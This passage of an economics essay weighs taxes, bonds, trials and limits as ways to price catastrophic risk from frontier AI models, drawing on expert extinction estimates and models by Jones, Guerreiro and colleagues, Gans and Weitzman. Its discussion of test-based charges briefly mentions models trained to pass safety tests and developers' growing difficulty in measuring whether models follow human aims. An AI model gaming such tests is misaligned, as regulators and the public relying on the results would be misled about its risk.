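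Jones also ran 10 million simulations with assumptions drawn at random, including a starting risk anywhere from 0% to 2%. On average, the best level of spending was 8.1% of GDP. In 65% of the runs it was best to spend at least 1% of GDP, but in 33% it was best to spend nothing. These percentages depend on the ranges he chose, so they don't measure how likely it is that spending is worthwhile. When he let the starting risk go as high as 10%, the average rose to 20.7%.

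Jones supports his figures by pointing out that Americans gave up about 4% of GDP during the COVID-19 pandemic, when the risk of death was around 0.3%. He acknowledges the comparison is limited, since the pandemic was short and few people think the country spent the right amount.

He ends his paper by asking whether governments should tax the chips that AI runs on and spend the money on safety research. The tax would have the weakness of any flat tax as a charge on risk, but it makes more sense as a way to fund research, because companies underfund research that their rivals can copy. However, 1% of American GDP is about $290 billion a year, so the 15.8% in his main case is about $4.6 trillion, far more than a tax on AI companies could raise.

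In Jones's main case, it isn't worth spending anything on the 1-in-10,000 risk in the tax example, because his formula justifies spending only when the risk is above roughly 0.3%. The two results differ because they assume different prices for safety. Jones assumes that spending a year's GDP, about $29 trillion, halves the avoidable risk, while the tax example assumes that $100 million of testing halves the whole risk. Nobody knows which is closer to the truth. One advantage of a tax is that the government doesn't need to know what safety costs, because developers will pay for it if it costs less than the tax it saves, and pay the tax otherwise. But the government still has to know the risk, and in Jones's model the right amount to spend rises from nothing to 23% of GDP as the risk rises from 0.1% to 2%.

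## Can such a tax be set when experts disagree about the odds?

The $1 billion charge in the last section assumed a 1-in-10,000 chance that a new model leads to an event that kills a million people. Experts don't agree on any such probability. Their published estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe range from less than 0.01% to 99.9%, and hardly any of them provide the information a tax office would need.

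### What the estimates measure

The table lists selected estimates, newest first. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 AI models a question that 1,321 AI researchers had answered in a 2023 survey. The figures for Marcus Williams and Geoffrey Irving come from *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), and the audience poll comes from *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes Dario Amodei, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists the two most extreme estimates, from the computer scientists Roman Yampolskiy and Yann LeCun.

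| Reported | Whose estimate | Event and conditions | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2026 | 241 AI models | Extinction, or an equally permanent and severe loss of power; no deadline | Median 10% |
| October 2026 | Marcus Williams, OpenAI | Extinction within three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown | 70% |
| October 2026 | Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | Extinction; no deadline | About 50% |
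| September 2026 | Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Extinction within ten years | Above 10% |
| March 2026 | Audience at a Harvard event | Nearly the same as for the AI models | Mean 50.5% |
| November 2025 | Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Something going catastrophically wrong for civilization | 10% to 25% |
| August 2025 | Roman Yampolskiy | "Doom" | 99.9% |
| August 2025 | Yann LeCun | "Doom" | Less than 0.01% |
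| 2023 | 1,321 AI researchers | The same as for the AI models | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |

Some of the spread comes from wording. Williams's 70% assumes that nobody slows AI down, so someone who expects strict rules could share his view of the technology and still give a much lower figure. *The AI Risk Spectrum* points out that "doom" can mean existential catastrophe, human extinction or permanent disempowerment.

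The estimate also depends on who is asked. The Harvard audience had chosen to attend an event on AI risk, and its mean was three times the researchers' mean. Experts who speak up in public aren't a random sample either. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collected warnings from nine of them after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September. Some warnings contain no number to put into a tax formula. That month, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quoted the researcher Paul Christiano as seeing "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term.

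Experts still disagree after allowing for all this. The 1,321 researchers all answered the same question, worded the same way, yet the middle 90% of their answers ran from 0% to 70%. Kauk notes that estimates from superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting events) differ about tenfold from those of specialists in the field.

The AI models' estimates are much closer together, with the middle 90% falling between 3.5% and 15.8%. But Kauk thinks the models are mostly repeating what people have written, including published polls. About 18% of their explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters. Developers also shape how their models answer, so a tax office that used these estimates would be relying on products made by the companies it taxes.

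None of these figures measures the risk that one new model adds, given its safeguards, and estimating that risk from them takes more guesswork. If the chance of a catastrophe within ten years is 10%, and 100 frontier models contribute to it equally, each adds about 0.1 percentage points. The tax on each model would then be $10 billion if the catastrophe killed a million people. If it caused human extinction, the tax would be $80 trillion per model, more than twice what the United States produces in a year.

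### From odds to dollars

A tenfold difference in the odds makes a tenfold difference in the charge. The table assumes the same event as before, which does $10 trillion of harm, and the same $100 million of testing, which halves the risk.

| Odds that the model causes the event | Charge without testing | Tax that testing saves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | $10 million | $5 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | $100 million | $50 million |
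| 1 in 10,000 | $1 billion | $500 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | $10 billion | $5 billion |
| 1 in 200 | $50 billion | $25 billion |
| 1 in 10 | $1 trillion | $500 billion |

Testing pays for itself once the odds are worse than 1 in 50,000. Once they are worse than 1 in 200, or 0.5%, the tax exceeds a year of OpenAI's revenue, which was running at an annual rate of about $50 billion at the end of November, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating...* (December 2026). No developer would expect to earn that back from one model, so the tax would work as a ban until the developer made the model much safer.

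This makes some of the disagreement harmless. Estimates of 1% and 10% both imply that the government should stop the release, and estimates of 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1 million both imply that the developer can skip this test and pay a modest sum. The disagreement matters when experts fall on opposite sides of these boundaries, like the two witnesses in the earlier section on damages, who put the odds at 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000.

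### When the developer is the optimist

The government may also disagree with the developer it is taxing. Guerreiro and colleagues built their analysis around the possibility that a developer sincerely believes its model is safe. In their analysis, one developer sells an AI system over two periods, representing the short run and the long run. It can release the system to everyone at once, or start with a limited group and perhaps learn how dangerous the system is. The harm to outsiders grows with the number of users. The developer never expects more harm than the rest of society does and usually expects less, and neither side changes its estimate merely because the other disagrees.

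If the government and the developer hold the same beliefs about the risk and the developer can pay, an ex post charge leads the developer to make the right choices about testing, release and withdrawal, because it expects to pay exactly what society expects to lose. A more optimistic developer expects to pay less. If the government puts the odds of the $10 trillion event at 1 in 10,000 and the developer puts them at 1 in 1 million, the developer treats an expected bill of $1 billion as one of $10 million, even if it is certain that a court would collect every dollar.

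An ex ante charge avoids most of this problem, because the developer owes the government's figure whatever it believes itself. Guerreiro and colleagues nevertheless find that the charge needs two corrections for the developer's beliefs. For the second period, when the developer decides on a full release, the right charge for each user is

N·h + χ·(h − d).

Here N is the number of people exposed, h is the harm to each of them that society expects from one more user, and d is the developer's own estimate of that harm. The first term is the ordinary charge. The symbol χ measures how much the developer itself suffers from the harm, from 0 if it doesn't suffer at all to 1 if it suffers as much as one household. The second term corrects for the fact that an optimistic developer also underestimates its own suffering.

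That second correction is tiny. If 340 million Americans are exposed and χ is 1, it can't exceed about $3 on a charge of $1 billion. Even if the developer counted the suffering of 5,000 staff, the correction would be at most about $15,000. If χ is 0, it disappears, and an ordinary charge leads to the right decision about release without anyone knowing what the developer thinks. (In an earlier version of the paper, from March 2025, Guerreiro and colleagues assumed that the developer always shares the harm, so the correction never disappeared.)

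The correction for the first period remains even when χ is 0. An optimistic developer wants too many people in the trial because it expects good news, which would open up the whole market. In the model, a trial with μ users reveals the danger with probability (μ/κ)^α, where κ is the number of users that makes discovery certain and α lies between 0 and 1. If α is one half, the developer's chosen number of users is proportional to the square of its expected gain from the information. A developer that expects to gain 50% more than society does will therefore run a trial 2.25 times as large as it should.

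The government could cancel this out by charging optimists more, but it can't see what a developer believes. If it asked, every developer would claim to be a pessimist. An executive's public warnings about AI would then help lower the company's tax bill, which would make them even harder to interpret. The best the government can do with an ordinary tax is set a single rate, which will be wrong for most developers because it suits only the average one.

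Guerreiro and colleagues propose trials and approval instead. The regulator sets a maximum number of trial users, balancing what it would learn against the harm the trial might do. Every developer in the model wants at least that many users, so each runs a trial of exactly the permitted size, whatever it privately believes. After seeing the results, the regulator either approves a full release or orders the developer to withdraw the system.

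Regulators already do something similar in finance. In 2015, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority began letting firms try new products on limited groups of customers, and more than 50 regulators have since adopted the approach. Guerreiro and colleagues also point to Anthropic, which in April 2026 gave its Claude Mythos model a restricted release first, partly to learn about its risks. When they first presented their paper, many people thought it implausible that a firm would hold back a product for that reason.

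### How far the result reaches

Approval has a narrower advantage over an ex ante tax than the paper's abstract suggests in saying that Pigouvian taxes fail. When the harm falls only on others, the tax leads the developer to make the right decision about full release, and only the size of the trial is wrong. For a product that might cause a disaster after full release, the size of the trial usually matters less than the release decision.

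Under an approval system, the government must still choose which odds to use. Suppose a model is worth $800 million to the economy. The regulator should approve it if the probability of the $10 trillion event is below 1 in 12,500 and refuse if it is above, so it needs nearly the same estimate as the tax office. Guerreiro and colleagues judge every outcome by the regulator's beliefs. If the developer's optimism were justified, their scheme would block good products, yet by their measure it would still be a success.

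*Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans, 2024) is more favorable to taxes. In its model, either of two rival technologies may turn out to be harmful, and scientists choose which one to improve. A tax equal to the expected harm leads to the best outcome, under a particular assumption about how research turns into progress. Guerreiro and colleagues attribute the difference between this result and theirs to beliefs. This seems right, because everyone in Gans's model agrees on the odds, and both corrections in Guerreiro and colleagues' formula are zero when beliefs are shared.

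Gans also considers a government that can tax only proven harms, which may be the most that politics allows. Suppose an established technology is worth 20 to its users and causes harm of 15. An untested rival is worth 10 and has an even chance of causing the same harm, or 7.5 on average. Society gains 5 from the established technology and 2.5 from the rival. But if the government taxes only the established technology for its harm, users gain 5 from it and 10 from the rival, so they switch to the rival. Taxing only proven harms therefore favours untested technologies. Gans finds that liability does at least as well as such a tax, because it makes firms consider possible harms too. This result depends on firms judging the odds as society does, which an optimistic developer doesn't.

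Guerreiro and colleagues also assume that a limited release teaches the regulator something. For common harms, such as fraud or faulty code, it probably would. For rare misuse it would teach very little. If one person in 100 million would use the model to build a weapon, a trial with a million users has about a 1% chance of including that person. Gans's formula for learning from use makes the same point. If the initial odds of danger are m, and a trial covering a share I of all use turns up nothing, the new odds are

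m(1 − I) / (m(1 − I) + 1 − m).

If m is 1 in 10,000 and I is 1%, the charge would fall from $1 billion to $990 million. Red-teamers, experts who deliberately try to misuse a model, would learn much more because they don't have to wait for a terrorist to use it. Guerreiro and colleagues discuss red-teaming but leave it out of their equations.

The paper's solution also requires that the system can be withdrawn, so it doesn't work for models that anyone can download. Withdrawal may also come too late if the model has already helped someone make a pathogen. When a release can't be undone, the solution becomes a single decision at the start whether to allow the system, based on the regulator's estimate of the odds.

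The model also has only one developer. If several developers were racing, each might want a rival to run the trial first and reveal the danger, and each would lose ground during its own trial. Requiring every developer to run the trial, like requiring a minimum testing period, would help within one country but not against developers abroad.

### Five ways to proceed

A government could still charge a tax while experts disagree, or it could set a limit instead. The options differ mainly in who decides which estimate of the odds to use.

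| Scheme | Who decides | How someone could game it | Error it risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pool experts' forecasts | Whoever picks the panel and the method of averaging | Pack the panel or give extreme answers | A precise figure with little behind it |
| Refundable bond | The regulator sets the sum, and the developer must earn the refund | Pay for favourable evidence | Shutting out safe firms that lack cash |
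| Low charge that rises on a schedule | The legislature | Release models before each rise, or lobby to postpone it | Charging too little in the most dangerous years |
| Charge based on test results | The testers | Train models to pass, or hire lenient testers | False reassurance |
| Limit instead of a price | The regulator | Comply on paper, or lobby for a looser limit | Blocking good models, or giving firms no reason to do better than the limit |

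The method of averaging experts' forecasts can matter as much as the forecasts themselves. The plain average of 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000 is about 1 in 2,000, which gives a charge of about $5 billion. The geometric mean, which treats a tenfold difference the same way in either direction, is 1 in 10,000 and gives a charge of $1 billion. If each expert is equally likely to be right, the plain average is the correct one, because expected harm is proportional to the odds. But it gives extreme forecasts a lot of influence. If nine panel members say 1 in 10,000 and one says 1 in 10, the average is about 1% and the charge is $101 billion, so one person has in effect banned the model. Using the median would avoid this, but it would also disregard that person's forecast even if they were the only one who understood the danger.

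Governments could give more weight to forecasters who do well on related questions whose answers will soon be known, such as how many serious AI incidents will happen next year. Careless or dishonest answers would then reduce a forecaster's influence. But doing well on such questions wouldn't show who is best at judging the odds of a disaster that has never happened.

Robert Costanza and Charles Perrings proposed refundable bonds for environmental damage in *A Flexible Assurance Bonding System for Improved Environmental Management* (1990). A firm deposits enough money to cover the largest damage that the best current evidence suggests it could do. It gets the money back with interest as it shows that the damage hasn't happened or will be smaller. The firm therefore has to prove that it is safe and has a reason to pay for research that might show this.

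No developer could deposit $10 trillion, but a developer could deposit the charge that the more worried expert would set. At odds of 1 in 1,000 that is $10 billion, and if research later showed the odds to be 1 in 10,000, the government would return $9 billion. If this took two years, and the deposit earned 4% when the developer could have earned 10% elsewhere, the developer would lose about $1.1 billion in returns on the refunded money. That would give it a strong reason to settle the question sooner. The same cost would keep out small developers whose models were safe, much as minimum asset rules do.

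The refund must depend on evidence about the risk, not on whether a disaster has happened. Gans notes that a government could refund a tax on expected harm if no harm became known. If the odds of disaster were 1 in 10,000, a developer that deposited $1 billion would lose only $100,000 on average, plus interest, because it would get the deposit back 9,999 times out of 10,000. Tan's penalty, which the developer posts before deployment, avoids this problem because the developer loses the money if it fails an independent safety check, whether or not anything goes wrong.

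**A low charge that rises.** A government could start with a charge that most experts think too low and commit to raising it unless new evidence gives it reason not to. The tax office would gain experience, and developers could plan for the higher charges. Suppose the charge on the model in the example starts at $100 million and doubles every year. Testing saves half the charge, so it becomes clearly worthwhile only in the third year, when the charge is $400 million. If Williams is right about the next three years, the third year is far too late. The schedule also gives developers a reason to release models before the charge rises. This plan suits a danger that develops slowly, because a few years of low charges would then do limited damage.

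**Charges based on test results.** The last section suggested this compromise, a standard charge with a discount for models that assessors find safer. Someone still has to translate a test score into odds, but the estimate can be rough if the precaution is good value. At odds of 1 in 10,000, the government could understate the risk almost fivefold and the $100 million of testing would still pay for itself. Expensive precautions need better estimates, because a smaller mistake in the odds would reverse the decision.

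The test is the weak point, because developers that choose and pay their own testers could expect the leniency that New York's garages showed their customers. Anthropic has warned investors that it may become less able to measure how well its models follow human aims, which suggests that even honest testers will struggle. Regulators could remove the incentive for leniency by assigning testers at random and paying them from the tax revenue, but this would not make the models easier to test.

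### A price or a limit?

The economist Martin Weitzman compared taxes and limits in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974). He assumed that firms know the cost of care better than the government does, so a tax on risk leaves the amount of risk uncertain, while a limit on risk leaves the cost of meeting it uncertain. As Guerreiro and colleagues summarize the argument, the limit is better when the marginal cost of care rises more slowly than its marginal benefit falls, because a small error in the tax rate would then cause a large change in the risk.

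The $10 billion example in the first section assumed that each $69 million of care halves the risk. Suppose the true figure is equally likely to be $35 million or $104 million, and only the firm knows which. A tax on the full expected harm leads the firm to the right level of risk either way, 0.5% in the first case and 1.5% in the second. A 1% limit is too loose in one case and too strict in the other, and costs society about $13 million on average. The tax does better because expected harm is proportional to the risk, so cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points prevents the same expected harm whether the risk starts at 1.1% or 0.2%.

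Weitzman's rule favors a limit over a tax when a small gain in capability would sharply increase the danger. If a slightly more capable model could guide an amateur through making a pathogen and the current one couldn't, a tax set slightly too low might not stop the developer from building the new model. A limit on capability would stop it even if the government had misjudged the developer's costs.

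Disagreement about the odds is a different kind of uncertainty, and in Weitzman's analysis it usually favours neither a tax nor a limit. Suppose the government thinks the risk without any care is 1%, when it is really 10%. By its own formula, no care is worth buying. It would therefore set a tax too low to change anything, or a limit too loose to change anything, and society would lose $670 million compared with the right policy. If it made the reverse mistake, both policies would lead the firm to spend $230 million on a risk that didn't justify it, and society would lose $140 million. Underestimating the risk is nearly five times as costly in this example, which is an argument for erring towards caution with either instrument. (The tax would also stop some worthwhile projects, so the gap is a little smaller than this.)

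Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell gave the main reply to Weitzman in *On the Superiority of Corrective Taxes to Quantity Regulation* (2002). They pointed out that he had compared a limit with a constant tax rate. A tax can rise with the harm, and if it follows the harm closely, it does better than a limit. For the model that could help make a pathogen, the rate could jump at the dangerous level of capability. Guerreiro and colleagues accept much the same point about their own rule, since a tax that took all of a developer's revenue unless it ran a trial of the right size would produce the same result. So the choice between a tax and a limit matters less than it first seems if the government can vary the rate, though the government still has to decide where the danger begins.

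### The worst cases

In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), Weitzman argued that when people have little experience of a danger, they can't rule out extreme outcomes, and the probability falls only slowly as the outcomes get worse, a pattern statisticians call a fat tail. If society would also give up almost anything to avoid losing everything, the expected loss has no upper limit. The result of any cost-benefit study then depends on the cutoff it sets for the worst outcomes.

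A simplified version of the $10 trillion example shows the difficulty. Suppose each tenfold increase in the size of a disaster makes it only five times less likely.

| Harm | Odds that the model causes it | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| $10 trillion | 1 in 10,000 | $1 billion |
| $100 trillion | 1 in 50,000 | $2 billion |
| $1 quadrillion | 1 in 250,000 | $4 billion |
| $10 quadrillion | 1 in 1.25 million | $8 billion |

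The tax would be $1 billion if it counted only the first row and $15 billion if it counted every row. More than half of the $15 billion comes from the disaster people know least about. If the odds fell more than tenfold with each step, the larger disasters would add less and less to the tax, and mistakes about them would hardly change it.

The economist William Nordhaus replied in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011) that Weitzman's result holds only under special conditions. The tail must be fat enough, and society must place an unlimited value on avoiding even the tiniest chance of ruin. But people accept small risks of a catastrophic asteroid strike without spending everything they have to prevent one.

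Nordhaus's reply removes the infinity but leaves most of the difficulty of setting a tax on AI. The last section's figure of $80 quadrillion for extinction is a rough limit, but at that figure a 1-in-10-million chance still adds $8 billion to the charge. A one-in-a-billion chance would add $80 million, and no trial, forecast or record of past accidents could distinguish between the two.

Combining the two instruments would make the policy depend less on that number. The government could forbid models with specified dangerous abilities, or require much stronger safeguards for them, and tax the rest on the risk of disasters up to some stated size. Experts would still argue about which abilities belong on the list, but red-teamers can test for an ability directly, whereas nobody can observe a 1-in-10-million chance. Developers would keep their models just short of the listed abilities, and the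 list would miss any danger that nobody had thought of.
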